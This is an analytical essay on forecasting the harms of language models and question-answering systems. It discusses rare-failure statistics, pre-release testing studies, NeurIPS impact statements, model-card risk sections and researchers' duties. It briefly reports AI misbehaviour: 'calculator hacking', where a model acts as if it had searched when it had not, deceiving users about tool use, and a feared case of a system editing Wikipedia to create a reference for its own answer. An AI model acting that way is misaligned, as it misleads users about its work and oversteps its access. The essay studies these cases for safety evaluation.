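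When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If a system answers 3,000 test questions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would fail 10,000 times if people then asked it ten million questions. To lower that limit to ten failures, the testers would need three million questions without a failure. A program could grade that many answers, but a panel of doctors could not. Questions that closely resemble one another also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

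*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from a small test. A language model may respond differently each time it receives the same query, so a single response shows only whether it failed on that occasion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response will show the unwanted behaviour. A model that safely refuses a query 999 times out of 1,000 would usually pass an ordinary test, but the query's elicitation probability is 0.1%.

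They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. If P is the highest value to expect among n queries, their method assumes that −log P shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose, for example, that P is 0.1% for 100 queries and 1% for 1,000. In base 10, −log P has fallen from 3 to 2, a factor of 2/3. It should then be 4/3 for 10,000 queries and 8/9 for 100,000, which correspond to P of about 5% and 13%. The researchers fitted this trend to the ten highest values in each test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high the worst flood in a century will be.

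Jones and colleagues tested the method on 2024 models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model, and some forecasts were much further off. The average error over that wider range was a factor of about 50, although the probabilities involved were mostly tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. In a smaller experiment that tested for useful instructions in any wording instead of one particular sentence, the forecasts' average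 error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues checked the method on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. A test of 3,000 questions could therefore support a forecast for three million, but a forecast for ten million would go beyond what they checked. Testers also have to know which behaviour they are looking for and be able to recognise it. The method could probably be adapted to wrong medicine doses, since a program can compare a dose with the correct one, but the experiments covered dangerous instructions and choices such as seeking power.

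Newer methods need fewer samples but have limitations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one that works on only one query at a time. The method alters a model so that the model fails more often, collects responses from the altered version, and weights them by how likely the original model was to produce them. With 500 responses, it can estimate failure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 responses from the original model would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

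*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model produces extreme outputs, without access to its inner workings. The method starts with mild cases and works up to severe ones. If one prompt in ten passes a mild threshold, and one in ten of those passes a stricter one, about one in 100 passes both. With as few as 200 prompts, the researchers could estimate how often a model produces extremely long responses. But the prompts are strings of word fragments that a program builds from random numbers, and the estimates varied substantially with how it built them. Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour happens in deployment.

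OpenAI has tested whether rates of misbehaviour measured before a model's release match the rates afterwards (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers took conversations from one version of ChatGPT, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had the next version write the response. An AI grader checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new version. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

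When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, where it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. Predicted and actual rates were also strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), though this is partly because some misbehaviours are consistently more common than others.

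For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The study did not focus on factual errors, so it is only indirect evidence about wrong answers.

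Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%. Researchers outside the company also lack its records of conversations. When the team instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough estimate.

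All these methods estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already thought of, though the OpenAI study also searched the simulated conversations for new kinds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the kinds of failure that testing can miss entirely. It builds on a method that biologists could use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. The estimate is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If six kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 3,000 tests, the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%.

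Li and colleagues developed an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers can check this limit after every test and stop once it is low enough. The researchers tried it on records of about 5,000 sessions in which AI agents helped people write software, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, although broader categories of failure would probably have required less.

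The fourth premise is therefore strongest for failure rates. An obvious kind of failure, such as giving a wrong medicine dose, may still be too rare to appear in a test. Extrapolation can narrow the range of possible rates, but only if the questions people ask later resemble those in the test.

### A world that adapts

Deployment can make later questions and documents differ from those in the test. Publishers who lose visitors to Google's summaries may write less or block Google, which changes the pages available for later summaries. Users who come to trust a chatbot may stop checking its answers. People with something to sell may write pages for the chatbot to quote.

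Testing would be useless if such changes followed no pattern. Li and colleagues call this version of their problem "hopeless", because when the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one case to the next, past cases provide no information about future ones. They can handle a known change by giving more weight to the types of question that will be more common in deployment, provided the testers know how much more common each will be.

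In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues measured how much changes in use mattered over a few months. They separated errors caused by changes in people's conversations from errors caused by the simulation not properly reproducing ChatGPT. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

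This is good evidence that people use successive versions of the same product in broadly similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about the first release of a new kind of product, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to sudden changes in what a model can do. They also found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

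Forecasting rates several years ahead is much harder, but the kind of harm may still be predictable because people have adapted to similar technology before. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this argument about pollution. A new technology may emit a familiar chemical, and regulators can predict the chemical's effects without fully understanding the technology. Website owners tried to manipulate search rankings long before chatbots existed, so a developer whose system answers questions from web pages should expect similar attempts.

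The comparison with chemicals is limited because chemicals behave the same way whatever people think of them. The article also lists technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage, and a general-purpose chatbot fits that description quite well.

Such adaptation hinders predictions of when harm will occur more than the other three predictions. A developer might reasonably expect publishers to lose visitors without knowing whether the first well-known site would close after six months or six years.

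### Failing to foresee and failing to try

When authors say they could not have foreseen a system's impact, it may be that nobody could have, or that they did not look. Boyarskaya and colleagues argue that the second explanation is often closer to the truth. They borrow the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts too limited to capture what happens.

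One study examined preprints of 35 papers accepted in 2020 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference had begun to require a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society. Some authors ruled out whole types of harm before looking for them. They saw no foreseeable risks because their work was "academic in nature", considered only wars and mass disasters to be harms, or left the matter to later engineers and users.

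One paper stated that its theoretical character made its impact "difficult to ascertain". Boyarskaya and colleagues list this among the encouraging examples because it admits uncertainty, but such a short statement is poor evidence of how much thought went into it. They also do not count how common each of their examples was.

A better way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a similar system had already caused the harm, and whether someone the authors could easily have consulted would have thought of it. Boyarskaya and colleagues stress that whether a harm is foreseeable depends on who is trying to foresee it. A specialist in language models may never have heard of Section 8 vouchers, but someone who advises tenants in New York would probably think of them within minutes. If the city's developers had asked such a person for test questions, they would not have needed to imagine much themselves.

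Calculator hacking is closer to a failure that nobody could have been expected to think of. It is an odd behavior that first appeared with GPT-5.1. Even so, Williams and colleagues found that their simulation would have revealed it before release, because it happened often enough to show up in ordinary conversations. Testing a system on the questions people actually ask can reveal some kinds of failure that authors would never have imagined.

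Boyarskaya and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a new harm is difficult, even if the harm seems obvious in hindsight. Checklists can help, but they can also narrow the search to the harms their writers had in mind.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a more general version of the problem, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

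The argument that authors cannot predict downstream impact covers only the first half of this dilemma, the lack of early knowledge. The second half is the difficulty of making changes later, which makes waiting for better evidence risky. Before release, researchers can retrain a language model or decide not to publish it, but they cannot later recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that almost all of the best language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT. Anyone who discovered a serious flaw in one of those models would have had to persuade many organisations to change their products.

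Taken literally, the dilemma implies that no new technology can be managed well, which history does not support. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as a particularly clear case, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts both nuclear power and civil aviation among the successes of the past forty years. Engineers could not calculate every way a reactor or an airliner might fail, so they added several layers of protection and learned from minor failures. It helped that a fairly small number of technically competent organisations ran the reactors and airlines. Most AI developers lack that advantage, because almost anyone can deploy a model that is free to download.

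Regulators limited car pollution after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Fixing a technology after release can be acceptable when the damage is reversible, but correcting a chatbot later does not help a person who has already taken the wrong dose of a medicine on its advice.

Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with his suggestions for dealing with it. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct later, keeping alternatives available, and making systems less sensitive to errors. A question-answering system that takes its answers from an index of documents is easier to correct than one that relies on what the model retained from training, because engineers can replace a faulty document without retraining the model. A city that keeps its telephone helpline when it adds a chatbot can turn the chatbot off and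 still answer people's questions.

Genus and Stirling also point out that people can learn from similar decisions. Nobody has experience with a technology that does not exist yet, but knowledge of comparable cases may be enough to avoid the biggest mistakes. Avoiding those mistakes is a much less demanding standard than predicting the full impact of a new model.

### Acting without an accurate forecast

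In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) argue that computer scientists tend to treat anticipation as mere prediction, and that many think it is impossible because they believe harm will happen whatever design choices they make. Katzman and colleagues define anticipation as imagining a wide range of possible effects and then acting to prevent the bad ones. They divide it into four steps: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. Their example is a hypothetical proposal by the US Department of Veterans Affairs to give veterans a chatbot for mental health support while they wait to see a counsellor.

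During planning, the team decides whom to involve, what to examine and how to respond to problems. A team that includes transgender veterans and social scientists is more likely to notice that the chatbot might handle some sensitive topics badly. If the team looks beyond the software to the department's other services, it may realise that veterans could come to depend on the chatbot and stop going to counselling.

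Foresight means working out such possibilities in more detail. For example, managers might treat heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut appointments with human counsellors. This could happen even if all the chatbot's answers were good, so no accuracy test would reveal the harm.

Action and governance might then include a commitment not to use the chatbot to save money, and a procedure for emergencies. The team would have to decide, for example, whether the chatbot should contact the police or a person the veteran has chosen. It can decide this without knowing how many veterans will be in danger or when. If the team cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level, Katzman and colleagues think it should consider not deploying the system.

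In the evaluation step, the team checks whether veterans' access to care has changed and whether its precautions worked. Katzman and colleagues argue that the team should not judge itself by how accurate its forecasts were. Suppose the team predicts that counselling services will shrink and persuades the department to protect them. If the services survive, the process has succeeded even though the forecast was wrong.

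This answers much of the original argument, because a team can often prevent a harm knowing only what kind of harm it is and roughly who would bear it. But if the services survive, the team cannot easily tell whether its commitment saved them or nobody was going to cut them anyway. A team could justify almost any precaution this way, including a useless one. Katzman and colleagues propose that evaluators examine how the team looked for harms, what it recorded and what it did in response, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet settled what counts as doing this well enough. If the department can introduce the chatbot at some clinics before others, comparing them would provide better evidence than the team's own records.

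## What authors foresaw and what happened

Many AI researchers have written down how they expected their work to affect society, so some of their forecasts can be compared with later events. NeurIPS created a large collection of these forecasts in 2020, when it required broader impact statements. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read statements from the conference's 1,899 papers in random order and stopped after 300, when new ones added little.

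### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Efficiency came up in 30% of the statements, bias in 24%, privacy in 19% and the environment in 10%. These counts include both harms and hoped-for benefits, such as a method that uses less electricity. Only 6% discussed effects on the media, mainly the spread of misinformation. The papers cover all of machine learning, so most authors had little reason to think about question answering in particular.

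Nearly two thirds of the statements mentioned who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as health care. About 10% mentioned when effects might occur, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from long-term ones.

Some authors wrote that they could not predict the effects of their work. One team described any ethical problems from applying its method to real data as an "indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect". In 27 statements, the authors said they expected no consequences, or at least no harmful ones, because their work was theoretical. In another 30, the authors also described their work as theoretical but named possible effects or allowed for indirect ones. One of these teams thought its results could help people design tools that prevent leaks of private information.

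Other authors wrote that their work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". The conference's guidance had suggested that sentence for theoretical papers, so readers can infer very little from it about whether anyone had looked for consequences.

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues give several reasons why broader impact statements might be thin. Predicting the uses of basic research is hard even for social scientists who specialise in it, and computer scientists rarely have that training. NeurIPS gave little guidance and did not explain precisely what the statements were for. Authors also had a deadline, and those at companies had an incentive to play down risks that could embarrass their employer.

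Authors had little to gain from a careful statement. The conference received over 11,000 submissions but sent only 13 to its ethics advisers. All 13 had strong technical reviews, and a reviewer had flagged an ethical concern in each. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The majority spent less than two hours on the statement.

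An older experiment suggests that help from specialists in other fields lets researchers foresee more risks. A British funding body asked nanoscience researchers to list the environmental, health and social risks of their proposed projects. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". According to Prunkl and colleagues, the applicants who went further had brought in such specialists.

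The NeurIPS statements show what people write in an hour or two at the end of a project, when hardly anything depends on it, so I would not treat them as a test of what researchers can foresee. NeurIPS has since replaced the statement with a checklist.

### What researchers say in interviews

Researchers may know more than they put in a paper. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities whose applied work could lead to systems for the public. All 20 thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. They mostly did so when a grant application, ethics form or conference required it, or after something had happened.

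Eighteen of the researchers interviewed recalled at least one case in which their own work had unintended consequences after testing or deployment. The interviewers' definition included welcome surprises, and some of the problems were small, so the number is less alarming than it sounds. In one case, people testing an app for sharing content found some of the content unsuitable, and the researcher spent more time on moderation than planned.

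A doctoral student in language technology was on a team that released a demonstration of its system along with a paper. The team expected few people to try it, as is usual with research prototypes, but the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The student spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter, and eventually posted a disclaimer.

The student told Do and colleagues that it is "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" without seeing a system in real use. In this case, though, the number of users surprised the team. Asking a few dozen outsiders to try to break the system before its release might have revealed many of the same failures.

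Several interviewees assumed that someone else was looking for problems. Some relied on their university's ethics board, but American boards protect study participants, and federal rules bar them from considering wider effects on society. Some students expected their supervisors to spot any trouble, while several professors believed that students were well prepared because most now take an ethics course.

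Good intentions also discourage researchers from looking for harm. One professor, whose research was meant to reduce an existing problem, said it therefore made no sense to worry about negative consequences. Do and colleagues used a small sample that they did not choose to be representative, but it supports the view that authors often fail to foresee harm because they never look for it.

### Two question-answering papers and later events

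Question-answering papers allow a closer comparison because systems like those they describe are now widely used. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS in 2020 with an impact statement of about 200 words. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026), an automated attempt to trace how research results build on one another, links 33,038 later contributions to the 2020 paper's method, directly or through intermediate work.

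Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, presented an OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers with references, much as many chat assistants do now. They discussed the system's risks at far greater length.

In the table, the forecasts dated 2020 come from Lewis and colleagues and those dated 2021 from Nakano and colleagues. The evidence comes from studies described in earlier sections.

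| Year | Forecast | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Retrieval makes answers more factual | Web search significantly improved factual accuracy in one of three models in 2026 | Partly borne out |
| 2020 | Adding a medical index would benefit society | Trials of medical chatbots have mixed results | Partly borne out |
| 2020 | The documents will contain errors and bias | Cited pages disagreed about 1.4% of the claims in Google's summaries | Borne out |
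| 2020 | People might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam | Malicious use was the most common cause of 499 incidents, with many deepfakes | Borne out for generative AI as a whole |
| 2020 | Language models may automate jobs in the coming decades | The period has barely begun | Too early to judge |
| 2021 | References could make people rely on answers too much | References raised trust in one experiment but went with less over-reliance in another | Partly borne out |
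| 2021 | Readers can easily follow up the sources | People click on fewer ordinary results when they see a summary | Possible, but many don't |
| 2021 | Accepting a question's assumptions could reinforce users' beliefs | Six models rejected false assumptions about voting in about 90% of answers | Mostly not borne out in that test |
| 2021 | Systems may pick references that persuade instead of fair ones | Audits checked whether sources supported claims, not whether they were balanced | Untested |
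| Neither | Websites lose visitors | Clicks on ordinary results fell by almost 40% | Missing |
| Neither | Answers are worse in some languages | 71% of election answers were accurate and complete in English, 55% in Spanish | Missing |

The forecast about over-reliance is the most impressive, because it concerns users' behaviour and not just the system's. Nakano and colleagues had some evidence for it, since the people they paid to assess answers had trouble spotting subtle false statements and WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. One test question asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed. WebGPT began its reply by saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true, while GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that could not search the web, replied that it had no comment.

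Their worry about questions with false assumptions also came from watching the system, which usually accepted them. Newer models do this less, at least on well-known falsehoods about elections. This improvement doesn't make the 2021 forecast a bad one, because developers may have reduced the problem partly in response to researchers who kept pointing it out.

Lewis and colleagues took their list of malicious uses from existing concerns about GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and wrote that these applied to their system "arguably to a lesser extent". Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a very similar warning about fake news and impersonation from another paper at the same NeurIPS conference. The warning was reasonable, but it would have fitted almost any system that writes text, and it did not cover what adding a search step might change.

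"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" included an experiment meant to show that engineers could update the system by replacing its index. The experiment used 82 positions, such as president of Peru, whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly with the 2018 index, but only 4% with the 2016 index. This also suggested that the system would often give outdated answers if nobody replaced its index.

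They presented this as an advantage, which it is if someone keeps the index up to date. Otherwise, the system will give old answers with no sign that anything is wrong. Roughly this happened when a company's search portal returned a "no dogs" rule from a five-year-old newsletter. The impact statement does not mention out-of-date documents, although the paper reports measurements of their effect a few pages earlier.

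Neither group mentioned that websites could lose visitors. This was harder to foresee from a research prototype, because the loss depends on a company such as Google putting answers above its search results. But a newspaper publisher who saw WebGPT in 2021 would probably have asked whether people would still visit the newspaper's site. The gap between languages was easier to foresee, because a researcher could have found it by asking the same questions in Spanish.

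None of these forecasts includes a rate, and only the one about jobs includes even a rough date. This fits the previous section's distinction between foreseeing a kind of harm and foreseeing how often or when it will happen. But two influential papers are a very small sample, and authors whose systems nobody adopted may have made equally good forecasts that no one will check.

Other question-answering papers contain shorter warnings. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) names health care and politics as areas where invented or distracted answers could pose serious risks. Later evidence on health summaries and voting deadlines supports both choices. The paper mainly uses the point to explain why its method was needed, though it acknowledges that the method still made mistakes. Other developers warned in general terms about biased or offensive answers,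 or left fairness checks to whoever uploaded a model.

### Ratings by dataset and an outside critique

A short form can prompt more specific forecasts than an open request for "broader impact". Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, assessed 53 datasets to find out which were suitable for studying how people use AI explanations. For each dataset with a realistic use, they recorded who might act on a system's output, what could go wrong, how likely and severe that would be, and who else might suffer.

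For a dataset about medical treatments, researchers listed patients among the people who could be affected, along with the clinicians who would use the system, and rated the risk high for both. For a dataset about cases before India's Supreme Court, they listed the parties to a case as well as the legal professionals. Each list took a few lines and included the third parties that impact statements often leave out.

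The ratings are less convincing for general question answering. Natural Questions is a dataset of questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues rated its risk as low because the questions "are not about critical information such as health, law, etc." The rating may be fair for the dataset itself, but Lewis and colleagues trained one of their systems on it and, in the same paper, suggested giving their method a medical index. Someone who relied on the low rating would have overlooked this use.

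They also used the best current model's performance on each dataset to estimate the likelihood of harm. They rated it low for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models had exceeded estimated human accuracy. A higher benchmark score can therefore lower the risk rating even if the system does no better on the questions people actually ask.

Critics who do not build a system may find it easier to question its purpose. In *Situating Search* (2022), the search researcher Chirag Shah and the linguist Emily Bender objected to proposals to have language models generate the information people look for. They argued that searching is useful in itself, because people compare sources, learn to judge them and come across things they weren't looking for. A system that removes those steps makes it harder to check where information came from.

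The drop in clicks supports part of this prediction, since people who don't open a page cannot compare it with the summary. It is less clear whether people are becoming worse at judging sources, because such a decline would take years to show up. Shah and Bender foresaw more about how users would behave than Lewis and colleagues did. The difference is smaller with Nakano and colleagues, who had already warned about over-reliance and unreliable sources.

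The comparison also favours critics in some ways. Shah and Bender devoted a whole paper to the subject, while Lewis and colleagues gave it two paragraphs at the end of a technical paper. People also tend to remember the critics who turned out to be right.

### Half a million model cards

Besides papers, developers can describe risks in model cards, which are documents that explain a model's uses and limits. Anyone who publishes a model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, can attach one. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. They searched for sections about risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, and found them in 64,116 cards, or 14%.

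Of those sections, 96% were exact duplicates of others. Most of the duplicates came from 52,983 cards in which the developer had left the site's standard request for information about risks unanswered. Others only referred readers to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any risks, and most of those were also copies.

Copying a real warning makes sense when an adapted model shares the original's flaws, but the copied section won't cover problems the adaptation introduced, such as worse answers on topics missing from the new training data.

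Risk reporting seems to have become worse. The share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% of 32,111 cards in October 2022 to 14%, and far fewer of the older sections were blank. By my calculation from the paper's figures, about 13% of all cards described actual risks in 2022, compared with 2% in 2024. (The paper gives two totals for the 2022 sections, and the higher one would make the 2022 figure 16%.) Rao and colleagues suggest that many newer models are adaptations whose developers reuse the original text, but the large number of unanswered templates probably explains more of the decline.

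### Stated risks and reported incidents

Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards and sort them into seven categories. They compared the results with the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and the AI Incident Database, which in January 2025 contained 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports.

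The table shows how each collection divides among the categories. It combines bias and system failures because the paper's text doesn't give separate figures for researchers. I calculated the 40% by subtracting the other categories from 100%.

| Kind of risk | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
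| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about problems they could see when testing a model. Their model cards mention texts too long to process, poor results in certain dialects and "biases toward anime female characters". Bias and toxic content made up 44% of their mentions and 27% of incidents, while system failures made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. Together, the two categories account for about half of the incidents, so developers were writing about problems that do occur.

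The gap is clearest for malicious use, which makes up 22% of incidents but only 4% of developers' mentions. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot here. The evidence is good for developers but rather weak for researchers, since malicious use makes up 17% of their mentions.

Even the gap for developers partly reflects the kinds of models they publish. Most models on Hugging Face work with language, while many of the scams in the news involved faked video. The database also includes a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. A developer who publishes a model that finds answers in Wikipedia has no reason to mention faked video or warehouse robots. A fairer comparison would match each model card with incidents involving the same kind of model.

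Misinformation is the most important risk for question answering, and the difference between its share of developers' stated risks (10%) and its share of incidents (13%) is too small to mean much. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on risks that people had sorted by hand, it matched their labels 83% of the time, and misinformation was among the categories where it differed most often. More worryingly, in the cards with original risk sections, misinformation's share of stated risks fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, as chatbots were coming into wide use.

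In the table, social and economic harm makes up 18% of researchers' lists and 4% of incidents. This gap is not enough to show that researchers over-forecast such harm. Each column adds up to 100%, so a surge in deepfake scams would reduce every other category's share of incidents even if those harms stayed as common as before. Social and economic harms also take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news, as Rao and colleagues point out.

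Over-reliance is probably under-reported too, so its small share of incidents (2%) doesn't show that developers were right to mention it so rarely (0.6% of mentions). In controlled experiments, people often accept wrong answers, and those who never discover the error can't report it.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

As with the veterans' chatbot, preventing a harm can make the forecast look mistaken. Nakano and colleagues worried that a system with full access to the web might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. They therefore considered it a safeguard that WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. If WebGPT never edited Wikipedia, that is not evidence of whether the worry was justified.

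Some of the researchers Do and colleagues interviewed had dropped a project or an idea because of its possible or actual consequences. One doctoral student's supervisor had turned down a proposal because it could have had harmful uses. There will be no incident report about the proposed system and no paper with an impact statement, so any comparison of published forecasts with reported harms leaves out some of the most successful foresight, and there is no good way to estimate how much.

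Vague forecasts are almost impossible to prove wrong. Rao and colleagues found model cards whose only warnings were that a model "makes mistakes" or "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Some later event will almost certainly match such a warning, but the warning would not have helped anyone prevent it. A specific forecast, such as that a system trained on English questions may give Spanish-speaking voters the wrong deadline, could turn out to be false, but a deployer would know what to test.

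## What researchers owe when they release models and data

A specific warning, such as the one about Spanish-speaking voters and deadlines, takes a minute to write. Researchers might still have no duty to write it, or they might owe much more, such as limiting who can download the model.

### The case for a duty

Suppose a university group trains a question-answering model on English documents and puts it on Hugging Face. A county election office builds a chatbot on it, and the chatbot gives some Spanish-speaking voters a deadline two days after the real one. The argument that the group owed these voters something has three premises: that releasing the model contributed to the harm, that the group could have foreseen harm of that kind, and that it could have made the harm less likely with reasonable effort.

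The group did contribute, in the sense that its model produced the wrong date. The county might otherwise have used another free model with the same weakness, but that does not fully excuse the group. If it did, ten groups that each released a flawed model could all use the same excuse, and none would be responsible. Contribution more plausibly comes in degrees. A group that had published a slightly faster way to train such models would have contributed much less.

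*Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, a 2024 white paper by Bliss, Butler and colleagues for the Computing Community Consortium, calls many problems "willfully unforeseen" because a proper analysis would have revealed them but people had reasons not to do one. Academic careers depend on publications and grants, so researchers have little incentive to dwell on what could go wrong. Bliss and colleagues conclude that people are responsible for effects they should have foreseen, even if they didn't foresee them.

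There has to be some limit on what we say researchers should have foreseen. Bliss and colleagues describe how MS-DOS, an operating system from the early 1980s, was designed for computers that one person used in isolation. It became unsuitable once people connected their computers to networks, but it would be harsh to blame the designers for every later security problem. The university group has less of an excuse, because published tests have already shown that chatbots do worse in Spanish.

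The premise about cost can be written as a comparison. A precaution is reasonable if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Researchers can decide whether a test is worth doing by comparing its cost with the harm it is expected to prevent. Lawyers call a version of this comparison the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing and checking 100 test questions in Spanish costs a research group $500, and that publishing the results lowers the chance of a $40,000 harm by five percentage points. The expected saving is $2,000, which is more than the $500 cost, so the test is worth doing.

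The comparison also helps show who should take a precaution. If forty organisations adapt the model and each runs the Spanish test itself, they spend $20,000 in total to learn what the group could have told them for $500. Other flaws are cheaper for the deployer to find. For example, only Airbus could easily discover that its manual named the engine in a heading the model never received.

Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 report that found correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it during design. That figure is old and concerns ordinary software, so it is only a rough guide. A model that thousands of people have downloaded may be impossible to correct fully.

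Some precautions don't require researchers to predict specific harms. If software collects personal information only from people who agree to it, a data breach exposes less of that information, however the attackers get in. A researcher who removes names from chatbot conversations before publishing them protects people from uses nobody has thought of yet.

### Objections to the duty

The county is responsible for how it used the model, probably more so than the university group. It knew who its voters were, decided to answer them in Spanish, and could have checked the answers against its own calendar. But the county's responsibility does not reduce the group's. The county could choose well only if it knew what the model had been trained on, and the group had that information. The group can more reasonably point to the county's choice once it has said clearly what the model was trained on,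 because a deployer who ignores a specific warning has little ground for blaming whoever wrote it.

Another objection is that knowledge is neutral and scientists should be free to pursue it. Elisa Hurley, writing as executive director of the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R, describes the traditional view that scientists should be able to ask what they want, while peer review filters out bad science. Hurley thinks scientists can have this freedom and still bear some responsibility for how their work is later used, because research relies on public money, labour and goodwill and is supposed to serve the public in return. Her argument is weaker for a company's laboratory, which spends its own money.

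A model is more than knowledge because people can use it directly. The finding that retrieval makes answers more accurate has to be built into a system before anyone can use it, but anyone with some programming skill can download a model and put it in front of voters the same afternoon. Researchers therefore have a duty to take care over what they release and what they tell people about it, but they remain free to study whatever they like.

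Restricting access can also harm science. Miller and colleagues could not have tested SQuAD systems on new kinds of text if the builders had kept the systems private. If only a few companies can use the most capable models, those companies decide who may study them and what products others can build. These are good reasons to reject a general duty to withhold models, but not to reject a duty to publish test results and known weaknesses, which help outsiders study the models.

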